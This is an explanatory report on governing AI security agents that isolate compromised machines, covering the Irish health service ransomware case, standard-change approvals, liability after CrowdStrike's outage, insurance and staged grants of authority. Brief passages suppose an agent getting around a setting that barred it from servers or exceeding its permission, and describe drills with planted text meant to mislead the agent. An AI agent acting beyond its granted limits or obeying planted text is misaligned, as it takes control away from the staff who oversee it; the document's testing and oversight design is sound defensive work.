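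The second hospital hired its own response firm on May 12, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The hospital and the Department of Health kept the ransomware from spreading through their systems. PwC concluded that a similar response would probably have prevented the widespread encryption at the HSE.

PwC attributes the HSE's failure to a lack of expertise, because staff didn't understand how serious the alerts were, and to a lack of procedures for handling them. The case therefore wasn't simply a dispute between security staff who wanted to isolate servers and IT staff who refused. The HSE had about 15 full-time staff in security roles, two of them students, and no single person responsible for cybersecurity. A clear owner would have helped only if that person had recognized the threat or called someone who could. The case is also weak evidence that attacks are too fast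 for people to handle, since the HSE had a week to respond after the attackers reached its servers.

Authority was unclear after the attack too. Hospitals began reporting failures at 2:50 a.m., and technical staff decided on a 5:10 call to disconnect the national health network. The HSE then told hospitals to switch off their systems and wait, with no agreed way for a hospital to make an exception. One hospital had an outside firm check its systems and resumed radiotherapy within a week. PwC cites this as an example of useful local decision-making and describes the hospital as unaffected, but elsewhere lists it among those with encrypted files.

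The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a decryption key after six days.

### What the surveys measure

The survey figures that Zeltser cites, 41% of organizations using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% using it informally, come from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). Another 13% want to use it but don't yet. Much of this use is for analyzing logs or explaining threats, so an organization without a policy isn't necessarily letting software isolate machines.

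Half of the security leaders in the SANS Institute survey reported a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley argues that a program the staff can't see governs little in practice. That is plausible, but the survey included 536 practitioners and only 57 leaders, so the 14-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce. Some leaders also reported a formal program while describing their organization as still in the early stages of writing its policy.

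ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, found in *The AI Security Gap* that 38% of organizations reported having a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. ISACA adds that having a control on paper matters less than being able to carry it out under time pressure. The HSE, for instance, had a response firm on contract, but this made no difference because nobody called the firm.

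None of these figures shows who may order containment or how long a request takes to get from security to IT operations. The manufacturer can find out both by recording, for its last ten server incidents, when the alert fired, when the security team requested action, when someone with authority approved it, and when the server was disconnected. If most of the delay falls between the request and the approval, a faster agent won't help much.

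### Approving containment as a standard change

IT operations teams usually require approval for any change to a live system, often at a regular meeting. Emergency changes go through faster but still need approval. A standard change is a routine, low-risk change that the company approves once as a type. Anyone with permission can then make it by following the written procedure.

The manufacturer can treat isolating an office workstation this way. The security and IT operations teams would both sign a procedure that specifies which alerts justify isolation, how many machines the software can isolate (at most five), whom it notifies and how to reverse the action. The software can then follow the procedure at night without bypassing the company's rules. If isolations start to cause trouble, IT operations can withdraw its approval for all of them without arguing over each one.

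Releasing a machine from isolation should also be a standard change. Otherwise the company could isolate the accountant's workstation in a minute but need a meeting before reconnecting it.

Isolating the production scheduler is too disruptive to be a standard change, but a narrower action might qualify, such as the partial block suggested earlier, which cuts the scheduler off only from the office network. The server team would need to test that block first.

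### Protected systems and tolerable downtime

The manufacturer also needs a list of systems that software and security staff may not isolate without permission. The people who run those systems should maintain it because they know what depends on each one, but they have an incentive to list everything. If they list all 300 servers, security will have to ask before isolating any of them, as under the old rule.

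Each entry should therefore include:

- the reason the system needs protection
- a phone number that someone answers at night
- an action that security may take instead of isolation
- an expiry date, after which the owner must renew the entry or lose it

An owner who can't provide a night contact should have to choose between paying for one and accepting isolation without permission.

The HSE had no up-to-date central list of its applications. During the recovery, its staff had to find out who owned some of them, how urgently they were needed and in some cases what they were for. They first restored seven applications from a list drawn up for regulators, and only later organized the work around complete clinical services.

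Business leaders should decide how long each system can be down, since they answer for the lost work. The manufacturer can then compare that limit with the time it takes to reverse a mistake. Suppose the finance director accepts six hours without the file server at night. If the on-call lead misses her page for 40 minutes and her backup takes another 40, they still release the server in about 81 minutes. Because that is well within the limit, the manufacturer has reason to consider letting software isolate the server at night, provided tests show that programs using it reconnect properly.

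The scheduler has a much smaller margin. At 2:10 a.m. the factory has 110 minutes of work left, so the same 81-minute delay would leave 29 minutes. Printed schedules for two eight-hour shifts would raise the limit to 16 hours. The scheduler should stay on the protected list until the factory manager has tried running the factory from printed schedules.

### One accountable person and a way back

An adviser at Splunk wrote in TechRadar that responsibility for what an AI system does stays with named leaders, usually the chief information security officer (CISO). That works for isolating workstations, where the CISO can judge both the threat and the disruption. It works less well for the scheduler, because the CISO doesn't answer for lost production. The manufacturer should make one person responsible for each workflow, perhaps the SOC manager for workstations and the factory manager for the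 scheduler, and give each a deputy who can decide at night.

Someone also has to settle disputes between the departments. PwC recommended that the HSE appoint a CISO who reports to a new head of technology and has access to the executive team. The head of technology would be responsible for both security and uptime and could weigh them against each other. That person might still favor uptime, so the CISO needs separate access to the executive team.

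Help-desk staff should be able to release a wrongly isolated machine, because they're the ones the accountant will call at eight in the morning. But a caller's word isn't enough, since an intruder could impersonate an employee, as the attackers at Co-op did. The help desk should release a machine only after the lead has marked its alert as false, or after completing a short check she has written. If the help desk has to wait for her, she should review the night's isolations before the office opens.

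### When an outside provider responds

Many companies pay for managed detection and response, a service in which the provider's analysts watch alerts around the clock and may contain intrusions. The customer chooses how much authority to give them. Among the services described earlier, Secureworks asks before acting by default, Sophos can act if nobody answers, and Microsoft's experts may act on any device the customer hasn't excluded.

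The table compares seven arrangements for isolating the manufacturer's file server. The times are invented and counted from the start of the intrusion. As in the earlier time budget, software needs 4 minutes in all, and waiting for the lead's answer adds 8 minutes on a weekday or 40 at night. The server's owner answers in 20 minutes on a weekday and 40 at night. A provider's analyst takes 10 minutes to triage an alert at any hour, replacing the one minute of automated triage.

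| Arrangement | Weekday | 2:10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The lead sends a ticket, which the server team reads after an hour or at 8 a.m. | 72 minutes | Almost 6 hours |
| The lead phones the server's owner for permission | 32 minutes | 84 minutes |
| The lead decides alone under a standard change | 12 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Software acts under a standard change | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The provider asks the lead | 21 minutes | 53 minutes |
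| The provider asks the lead and acts after 15 minutes without an answer | 21 minutes | 28 minutes |
| The provider acts without asking | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |

On a weekday, letting the lead decide alone cuts the response from 32 minutes to 12, well under the average breakout time of 29 minutes. This requires an agreement between two departments but no new software. At night, she is too slow even with full authority.

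At night, a provider with authority to act would isolate the server in 13 minutes, and a person would still make the decision. For a small SOC, this is a serious alternative to giving software authority over servers. A provider that must ask first is slower at night than the lead acting alone, because its analyst's 10 minutes are added to her 40. If she then has to phone the server's owner, the response takes 93 minutes.

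With the 15-minute limit, the response comes one minute ahead of the average intruder. A five-minute limit would cut the night response to 18 minutes, but on a weekday the provider would then act before the lead had time to answer.

Providers know less about the business than the customer's own staff. An analyst who watches many companies may not know that SRV-014 schedules production, so the protected list has to be in the provider's console, where it can block the action. If the provider may isolate everything except listed machines, a forgotten server can go offline by mistake, but if it may isolate only listed machines, a forgotten server stays connected to an intruder. The manufacturer could let the provider isolate any of its 4,000 workstations except those it lists, since a mistake there does less harm, and only the servers it lists.

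A provider's authority also covers only the organizations that grant it. After the attack, the HSE's response firm monitored the HSE's systems and those of the hospitals on the shared network. PwC called this the HSE's most crucial defense against more ransomware, but the HSE had no power to make independently run hospitals keep the service. The manufacturer would have the same problem with a supplier or subsidiary connected to its network. It can't order that their machines be isolated, but it can require them to agree, as a condition of connecting, that it may cut the connection.

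## Liability when an automated response stops the business

Suppose the manufacturer's agent isolates the production scheduler at 2:10 on a Monday morning because it mistakes a routine software installation for an intrusion. The scheduler then loses contact with the EDR console, so nobody can release it remotely, and it stays offline for 24 hours. The factory runs out of scheduled work at four and stands idle for the remaining 22 hours. The manufacturer loses $600,000, more than the $250,000 assumed earlier because the outage lasts so long. All of these figures are invented:

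- $450,000 in profit on lost production
- $50,000 for repairs and overtime
- $100,000 in penalties that the manufacturer owes its clients for late deliveries

Several parties could claim money from one another. The table gives the usual position for businesses in the United States and Europe, though details vary by country and contract.

| Claim | Basis | Main obstacle | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
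| Clients against the manufacturer | Delivery contracts | A clause excusing delays beyond its control, which is hard to invoke when it chose to use the agent | Largely settled |
| Manufacturer against the agent's vendor | Breach of contract or gross negligence | Limits on liability, and the manufacturer's own permission | Courts usually enforce the limits, but whether a wrong judgement by an agent is a breach is open |
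| Manufacturer against a managed-service provider | Failure to follow the agreed procedure or take reasonable care | The provider's own limits, and its argument that the vendor's software made the mistake | Settled for human analysts, open for agents |
| Clients against the vendor | Negligence | They have no contract with the vendor and lost only money | Such claims usually fail |
| Insurer against the vendor | An insurer that pays takes over the manufacturer's claim | The insurer is bound by the same limits as the manufacturer | Largely settled |

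### What the vendor promises

CrowdStrike typically warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and, in all important respects, with its online documentation, according to its quarterly report to April 30, 2026 (CrowdStrike, 2026). Wrongly isolating a machine may not breach either warranty. If the documentation describes an agent that isolates machines it judges to be compromised, an agent that isolates a healthy machine by mistake has still worked as described.

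Even when a vendor breaks a promise, its contract usually limits what it owes. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the manufacturer pays $120,000 a year on such terms, it cannot recover the $450,000 in lost profit. It can claim the $50,000 for repairs and overtime, and the $100,000 in penalties if a court treats them as a direct loss. Of the $600,000 total, the vendor would therefore owe $50,000, or the capped $120,000 if the penalties count.

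Liability also depends on what the manufacturer allowed the agent to do. If an employee had listed the scheduler as an office workstation, the agent acted within its permission, and the vendor has a good defense. If the manufacturer had excluded the scheduler and the agent isolated it anyway, the vendor's software exceeded its permission.

A small company probably can't negotiate a high liability cap for every mistake. It has a better chance of getting one that applies only when the agent breaks a limit the customer set, because the vendor controls that risk. The contract should state those limits, including the protected list and the maximum of five isolations, so that nobody can dispute them later.

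### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The most important test of such limits so far is a lawsuit over the defective CrowdStrike file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at more than $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. The complaint (Delta Air Lines, 2024) alleges computer trespass, interference with its property, breach of contract, fraud by omission, a product defect, gross negligence and unfair business practices. It also seeks punitive damages and legal fees.

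Delta has good reason to look beyond breach of contract because, according to NBC Philadelphia, its agreement with CrowdStrike limits the vendor's liability and caps damages. Courts in many American states won't let a contract excuse gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care. A claim under a computer-trespass statute may also survive where an ordinary negligence claim would not.

CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss Delta's suit, arguing that it was an attempt to get around their contract. It relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence suits over purely financial losses that a contract already covers. CrowdStrike also says it had authorization for the update, according to ch-aviation.

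On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence and computer trespass claims against CrowdStrike proceed. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes her as saying that, on Delta's account, testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. She also cited the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong". On the trespass claim, ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* reports Delta's allegation that it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike forced the file through.

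News reports disagree about whether Delta's fraud claim survived. The Star says a narrowed version did, concerning a promise not to introduce an unauthorized "back door" into Delta's computers. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud among the claims the judge dismissed, along with product liability and deceptive practices. It also suggests that the contract would cap any damages. Lawyers it cites say a Georgia judge can dismiss a suit at this stage only if certain that no claim could succeed. The ruling therefore lets Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, but doesn't establish that it was.

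According to CrowdStrike's quarterly report, the two sides were still exchanging evidence. In June 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had also sued Delta and that both suits were pending. Almost two years after the outage, no court had decided who should pay.

Even without any such decision, the outage had cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance by April 30, 2026, as *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, and the later quarterly report together show. Much of that is probably legal and other professional fees. The company calls its settlement offers to customers immaterial and expects insurance to cover all of them.

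### Shareholders and passengers

CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, saying the company had concealed poor testing. Its share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit on January 12, 2026. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that he found two statements about meeting federal security requirements questionable but saw no strong sign of intent to deceive. The shareholders didn't appeal, so the judgment is final. In March and April, courts dismissed the remaining suits that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf against its officers and directors.

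Airline passengers also lost. In June 2025, Pitman dismissed their suit because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026, in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), an unpublished opinion that gives no reasoning beyond the word "affirmed". The passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, and one then petitioned the Supreme Court, as *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reported in September.

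The passengers lost because of the 1978 airline law, which doesn't apply to factories, so their defeat offers little protection to a vendor whose agent stops one. The manufacturer's clients would have to overcome the economic loss rule to recover from the vendor, and most would find it easier to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

Delta's passengers have done the same, and a federal judge let them revive some claims against the airline (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). The US Department of Transportation also investigated how Delta treated its passengers, although CrowdStrike's file had caused the crashes. It closed the case after finding that Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help. A company that responds well to its customers can therefore reduce its exposure, whatever it later recovers from the vendor.

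### Why a wrong judgement may be treated differently

No court appears to have published a ruling on a security agent that contained the wrong machine. Delta's case would be an imperfect guide even if Delta won.

A test on a few machines would probably have exposed the defective file, but an agent that correctly handles 95% of alerts could pass many tests and still isolate the scheduler. A court would have to decide whether a 5% error rate amounted to carelessness, which might depend on what the vendor told customers about that rate.

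Delta also says it never agreed to the update, but the manufacturer switched on automatic isolation, so a trespass claim would be much harder for it. Finally, the vendor could blame the customer for the length of the outage. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and United only about 1,500, so CrowdStrike can argue that Delta's own systems explain much of its loss. The manufacturer's vendor would argue that someone should have released the scheduler by hand before the end of the shift.

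Some failures by an agent would look much more like Delta's case. A vendor might change the model behind thousands of customers' agents overnight without testing the change or releasing it in stages. An agent might also get around a setting that barred it from servers. The manufacturer could plausibly argue gross negligence in both situations, and in the second it could also argue that the vendor had no authorization. These predictions assume a court that reasons as Judge Ellerbe did.

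### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the producer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Only natural persons can claim. They can claim for injury, damage to property and destroyed data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. The directive therefore wouldn't help the manufacturer recover its lost production.

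The directive could help a worker injured because an agent isolated the oven's operator screen. The vendor couldn't rely on the liability cap in its contract, because the directive bars producers from limiting this liability by contract. A court can also order a producer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the producer refuses.

Two other laws govern how companies manage security, but neither determines who pays for a wrong isolation. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that member states had to write into national law by October 17, 2024, requires the management of covered companies to approve and oversee security measures. Managers can be liable if the company fails to meet the directive's security requirements. The directive covers many energy, transport and health organizations and some kinds of manufacturing, so whether it covers the manufacturer depends on what its parts are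 for. A wrong isolation that seriously disrupts a covered service may also have to be reported, with an early warning due within 24 hours.

DORA, a regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, makes management ultimately responsible for technology risk. A firm stays responsible for work it outsources. A bank's board therefore can't transfer its regulatory duty to the company that sold it the agent, even if the contract makes the vendor pay for mistakes.

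The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems need logs and human oversight, among other things. According to one of the act's recitals, which guide how courts read the law but aren't binding, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. That probably exempts an agent that only detects and contains intrusions at a power company. An agent that also balances loads on the grid would be harder to exempt. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for this category to December 2, 2027.

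### What insurance would pay

Many cyber policies cover income lost because of an attack. A false containment involves no attack, so the manufacturer needs system-failure cover, which pays when the company's systems go down for other reasons. The manufacturer should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that this includes outages caused by a deliberate action of its own security software. Otherwise, the insurer could argue that an isolation that worked as designed is not a failure.

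Most policies also have a waiting period before cover begins. With a 12-hour wait from the moment the factory stops, the policy covers only the last ten hours or so of the outage, about $206,000 of the $450,000 in lost profit. If the manufacturer must also bear the first $100,000 of each claim, it receives about $106,000. After that and the vendor's $50,000 to $120,000, the manufacturer still pays between 62% and 74% of the $600,000.

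A four-hour stoppage would end within the policy's waiting period, so the insurer would pay nothing. Insurance therefore covers little of the loss from ordinary mistakes, and a company that expects its agent to cause a few short outages has to budget for them itself.

A dispute over the 2024 outage shows that coverage can depend on policy wording. United Airlines says it lost over $113.6 million and that seven of the eight insurers in its cyber program accepted the claim. United sued the eighth, Homesite, for $5 million in July 2026, and Homesite asked a court to rule that it owes nothing. According to ch-aviation, Homesite calls United's payments to stranded passengers "operational choices" made without its written consent, while United says the government required them. The manufacturer could face the same objection if it compensated clients generously before asking its insurer.

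Homesite also argues that money United recovered from others should reduce United's claim, and should not count toward the first $50 million, which United must bear itself. Under Homesite's reading, a $50,000 credit from the manufacturer's vendor for lost production would cut the insurance payment by $50,000.

Such disputes can take years. Southwest Airlines is still litigating over a computer failure in July 2016. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling in policyholders' favor, which read the policy's definition of loss broadly and allowed Southwest to pursue its claim that the insurer, Liberty, had refused coverage in bad faith.

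Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property, so these exclusions would matter more after an accident at the oven than after a day without the scheduler. The manufacturer should check its cyber policy separately, because a broadly worded AI exclusion there could remove its cover for the scheduler outage.

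### Liability for not acting

A company can also face claims because its software did not act. Suppose an intruder steals passwords at 2:10 a.m., the agent recommends isolating the workstation, and the on-call lead is asleep. By 3 a.m. the intruder has copied the clients' designs. The clients could argue that a reasonably careful company would have let the software act on its own. Similarly, antivirus software at Ireland's health service detected an attacker's tools and could have blocked them, but did not.

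Courts often judge care partly by published guidance and common practice. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider automating some containment, which would help the clients. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions by agents, which would help a company that waited before isolating a server. A manufacturer that isolates workstations automatically but asks a person before isolating the scheduler could cite both. It is uncertain how a court would weigh them, but failing to automate containment of ordinary workstations will become harder to defend as more companies do it.

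CrowdStrike offers customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a breach, but its report mentions no comparable warranty for a wrong isolation. On paper, a vendor with those terms loses more by missing an intruder than by stopping a factory, so the manufacturer shouldn't accept the vendor's default settings for servers. It should also check whether requiring human approval would void any breach warranty, since these warranties usually come with conditions.

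### The records that would decide a dispute

Most of the arguments in the scheduler case depend on facts that are easy to save on Monday but hard to reconstruct a year later.

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to isolate the scheduler? | The signed authorization, the protected list and the login's permissions, as they stood at 2:10 a.m. |
| Was its judgement careless? | The alert, the evidence it retrieved, its confidence score, and the version of the model and instructions |
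| Did the vendor change something without testing it? | Release notes, test results and the times at which each group of customers got the change |
| What did the software actually do? | The EDR console's own log of the order and its result |
| Why did the outage last a day? | Pages, phone calls and attempts to release the machine, with times |
| How much did it cost? | Production schedules, stock records and clients' written claims |

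The vendor will hold some of this, including the test results and perhaps the agent's full record of its investigation. The contract should require the vendor to hand over these records after an outage, since a customer without that right may have to sue to see them. The manufacturer should export the rest to storage that neither the agent nor the vendor can change.

Security products often delete logs after a few weeks or months. United sued its insurer two years after the CrowdStrike outage, and Delta was still gathering evidence after 21 months. If an automated isolation stops a factory, the company should suspend log deletion the same day and notify its insurer, because late notice can give the insurer another reason to refuse the claim.

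## Extending authority step by step

The manufacturer can also use its records of the agent's decisions to judge whether the agent should have more authority. It can extend that authority in five stages. One is shadow mode, in which the agent records what it would have done but does not act. A later stage is a pre-approved action set, a list of narrow actions the agent may take without case-by-case approval when stated conditions hold.

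| Stage | Entry test | What to measure | When to move on or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record existing authority | Somebody agrees to own the list | Permissions that differ from what the company thought it had granted | Move on when every grant has an owner and an expiry date. Reduce a grant that nobody will own to approval. |
| Shadow mode | The agent's login can only read, and the company has written down what success means | Wrong proposals, missed attacks, time to a proposal | Move on after a quarter with at most one wrong isolation in 120, and no more missed drills than the analysts. Otherwise change the agent and start again. |
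| Propose and wait | Staff have released a test machine of every kind | Wrong proposals, planted requests that the lead rejects, failed actions, time to release | Move on after another quarter that meets the same limits. Go back to shadow mode when the model changes. |
| Act within a pre-approved set | Staff have tested the cap, the list of targets and the stop switch | Wrong isolations, missed drills, times the agent reached its cap | Renew on the expiry date. Go back to approval after four wrong isolations in a quarter, or one action outside the limits. |
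| Widen or withdraw | The agent has a good record on the same action and type of machine | The same things, counted separately for the new part | Put the new part through shadow mode first. Withdraw it without touching the rest if it fails. |

*SENTINEL-RL* lists five concerns that security chiefs raise before they authorize any agent: the consequences of false alarms, whether staff can reverse every action, how to test containment safely, whether the records satisfy auditors, and when a person must step in. The manufacturer should settle all five before the agent can change anything. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has a similar four-stage scheme. The company considers the most important step to be the one from recommending actions to taking them after approval, because the software then gains a way to carry out its decisions.

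### What software may already do

A company usually starts with more automation than it realizes. IACD's *Low Regret Automated Response* (2018) noted that many organizations review each response action before their own tools take it, yet let an antivirus vendor take the same action without knowing what prompted it. The manufacturer's list should therefore include antivirus quarantine, account lockouts, mail filtering and any action an outside provider may take.

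Zeltser advises describing how each workflow runs today, even if nobody intended it to run that way. Testing whether the agent's login can isolate a server belongs in this stage, because a forgotten permission is easier to find by testing than by reading a settings page.

### Judging shadow results

Brian Blakley, security chief at Bellini Capital, told Help Net Security (*Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance*, 2026) that companies should define success before a pilot starts and score the project again after launch. A team that picks its measure afterwards can usually find one that makes the project look good.

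In shadow mode, the agent should store its verdict before an analyst decides, and the analyst shouldn't see it. Otherwise the analyst may copy the agent, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the agent is right.

Randall Degges of Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, told IT Brew that companies should log every decision the AI makes, have a person judge whether they would have made the same one, and score how often they agree. As the score approaches 100%, he said, people feel confident removing the human. For security alerts, that score can be very misleading, because if 99 alerts in 100 are harmless, software that dismisses everything agrees with a perfect analyst 99% of the time.

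Analysts also make mistakes, so someone has to compare both verdicts with what later proved true. Suppose a quarter of shadow mode gives these invented results:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's verdict | Machines | Really compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Isolate | 112 | 111 |
| Isolate | Leave | 8 | 5 |
| Leave | Isolate | 6 | 4 |
| Leave | Leave | 5,874 | Unknown |

The analysts agreed with 112 of the agent's 120 proposals, including one that was wrong. Of the eight they disagreed with, three were wrong, so the agent made four wrong proposals in total. Of 120 machines known to be compromised, the agent also missed four that the analysts isolated. The company should also record, as Barnes did, whether the agent checked the evidence first.

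The last row is the hardest to check. If staff re-examined 300 of those 5,874 alerts and found no attack, up to 1% of the total could still be attacks, or about 59 machines. Wrong verdicts can also take a long time to discover. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. The manufacturer should therefore keep its shadow records for at least a year and correct the scores when an old verdict turns out to be wrong.

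Even with better scoring, shadow mode can't show whether an isolation would have worked or which users it would have disrupted, because the agent doesn't isolate anything. The intruder also keeps moving after the point where the agent would have acted, so the agent's later proposals respond to an attack it might have stopped.

### Simulated intrusions

Real intrusions are too rare to show how often an agent misses them, so the company has to stage some. A tester with permission steals a password on a test machine, tries it on a server and leaves the traces an attacker would. Some tests should include planted text meant to mislead the agent. Others should be harmless jobs that look like attacks, to catch an agent that avoids missing intrusions by isolating everything.

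Staff can also replay recorded activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replays 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, and its agents must fetch their own evidence from a live log system. The paper also introduces AIDA, in which one agent must commit to a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges both positions against the evidence or asks for another round. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It reduced the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%.

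AIDA passed 18.4% of the alerts, about 229, to analysts, which matters because software could miss nothing by passing on every alert. The test also favored AIDA, which the researchers designed after studying how other agents failed on the same alerts. All 1,247 alerts come from one scenario, so AIDA could do much worse against a different attack. Its rule about dismissals still seems worth copying, because the manufacturer loses more by ignoring a real theft than by reviewing a harmless alert.

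If the manufacturer runs one drill every working day, it will complete about 60 in a quarter. An agent that catches all 60 could still miss up to about 5% of similar attacks.

### How many proposals are enough

These limits come from the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate after n proposals with no errors. If the true error rate is e and the proposals are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5%, so an agent with a higher error rate would produce an error-free record less than one time in 20. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

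If an agent makes no errors in 300 proposals, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/300, or 1%. At 40 proposals a month, reaching 300 takes seven and a half months. Three errors in 300 proposals give an observed error rate of 1%, but an upper bound of about 2.6%. After one quarter, or 120 proposals, the upper bound is 2.5% with no errors and about 3.9% with one.

Similar alerts are not independent, so the real bounds are higher. If one detection rule correctly flags the same malware on ten workstations, the company has effectively tested the agent only once. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of alerts in each group and ρ measures how strongly they succeed or fail together, from 0 to 1. If the 300 proposals come in groups of ten and ρ is 1, they count as only 30 independent proposals, and the bound is almost 10% instead of 1%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as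 about 55, and the bound is about 5%.

The count restarts when the model changes, because the old record describes software that the manufacturer no longer runs. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, the manufacturer never gets more than 120 proposals from one version, so the bound never falls below 2.5%.

If the vendor lets it delay the change, the manufacturer can recover some of the lost evidence by saving its past alerts and drills and running the new version on all of them before switching. Some updates come without notice, and Blakley's team tests for these. The manufacturer could run the same ten saved alerts through the agent several times every morning and investigate if the verdicts shift.

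### How much evidence each action needs

The earlier comparison between the cost of a wrong action and the cost of waiting shows how good the agent's record has to be. For an ordinary workstation, acting at once is worthwhile if more than 17% of the alerts are real. An agent could therefore be wrong in most cases and still save money, though employees would tolerate that only briefly. If the 120 proposals had only 40 separate causes and the agent got one of those wrong, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 11%, far below the 83% that the formula allows.

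Long tests also cost money. About 23 of the 40 monthly proposals come between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. If waiting for the on-call lead costs $1,000 on average, these delays cost up to $23,000 a month, or almost $70,000 for a quarter in shadow mode. Wrong isolations at a 5% error rate would cost about $230 a month. The fixed playbook for password theft should therefore start isolating workstations at night as soon as staff have tested it, while the agent goes through its trial.

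The production scheduler, by contrast, gets too few alerts for the agent to earn this authority from its record alone. At night, more than 71% of those alerts must be real before software should isolate the scheduler without waiting. Showing that takes nine correct proposals in a row, or three years at three alerts a year. On a weekday, when the threshold is 93%, it would take about 13 years. No vendor will keep a model unchanged that long. Drills and printed schedules help far more.

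### Proposing, then acting

Staff must be able to undo the agent's actions before it is allowed to act, even with approval. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* (2026) recommends that an agent that can isolate a machine also be able to reconnect it cleanly, and that an agent that can push a firewall rule also be able to withdraw it without an emergency change. According to the article, a company isn't ready to automate an action that can't be reliably undone. At the manufacturer, the help desk reconnects machines using its own login.

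At the approval stage, the lead sees each proposal before she decides, so her agreement is only weak evidence that the agent is right. The manufacturer can send her one alert in ten without the agent's verdict, which gives about four independent comparisons a month. Someone should also check the approved isolations a week later.

Once software acts without human approval, a wrong isolation at 2 a.m. may go unnoticed until the user arrives. The lead already has to review each night's isolations so that the help desk can release machines, and she can record the errors at the same time. Drills should continue every month, because a list of isolations doesn't show the attacks the agent missed.

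### Promotion, withdrawal and expiry

In Zeltser's sample row for isolating machines, an agent gains authority to isolate up to five workstations per incident after a clean quarter, and needs approval again after two false isolations in a quarter. He compares this to training doctors, who earn the right to work unsupervised by working under supervision. In his summary for the SANS Institute, an agent that deletes fraudulent mail likewise loses that authority after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter.

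At 120 isolations a quarter, these rules are good at stopping a bad agent and hard on a good one:

| True error rate | Chance of a clean quarter | Chance of two or more errors in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 34% |
| 2% | 9% | 69% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 98% |

An agent with a 1% error rate, which most companies would be glad to have, would keep gaining and losing its authority and hold it a little less than half the time. One with a 2% error rate, the upper end of what Slankamenac thought leaders might accept, would hold it about a tenth of the time. The effect of the rules also depends on the number of isolations. A company with 12 isolations a quarter could have a quarter without errors even with an agent that errs 20% of the time, while a company with 1,200 would almost never have one. Zeltser made up these values as examples, so each company should work out its own.

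The manufacturer's version promotes an agent that makes no more than one error in a quarter and withdraws authority after four. Under these rules, an agent with a 1% error rate earns promotion in 66% of quarters and loses authority in 3%. An agent with a 5% error rate earns promotion in fewer than 2% of quarters and loses authority in 86%. Even after a single error, the company requires approval for the detection rule that caused it until somebody explains the error.

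Under Zeltser's scheme, every grant also expires, and the agent then needs approval to act, even for lookups, until the accountable person renews the grant based on the agent's recent record. Zeltser makes this inconvenient on purpose so that people renew on time. For the manufacturer, this rule goes too far. If a grant expired at midnight on a Friday, the response to the next theft would wait 44 minutes for the lead's approval, and the agent couldn't gather evidence while it waited. Grants should expire on a weekday morning, with a reminder a month before. After expiry, lookups should continue without approval, and preset blocks should stay on until somebody decides to remove them.

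Withdrawing authority has to be quicker than extending it. Zeltser lets only the accountable person widen a grant and suggests tracking how long it takes to change the software's permissions after something goes wrong. The manufacturer's lead should be able to withdraw any grant within minutes, even at night.

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is a simpler design. As Zeltser describes it, the matrix lists fast actions that are "small and reversible by design", each with a named approver and a written way to undo it. Listed actions run automatically, and all others wait for a person. This suits a small SOC, but the list also needs expiry dates and error limits.

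### Published results

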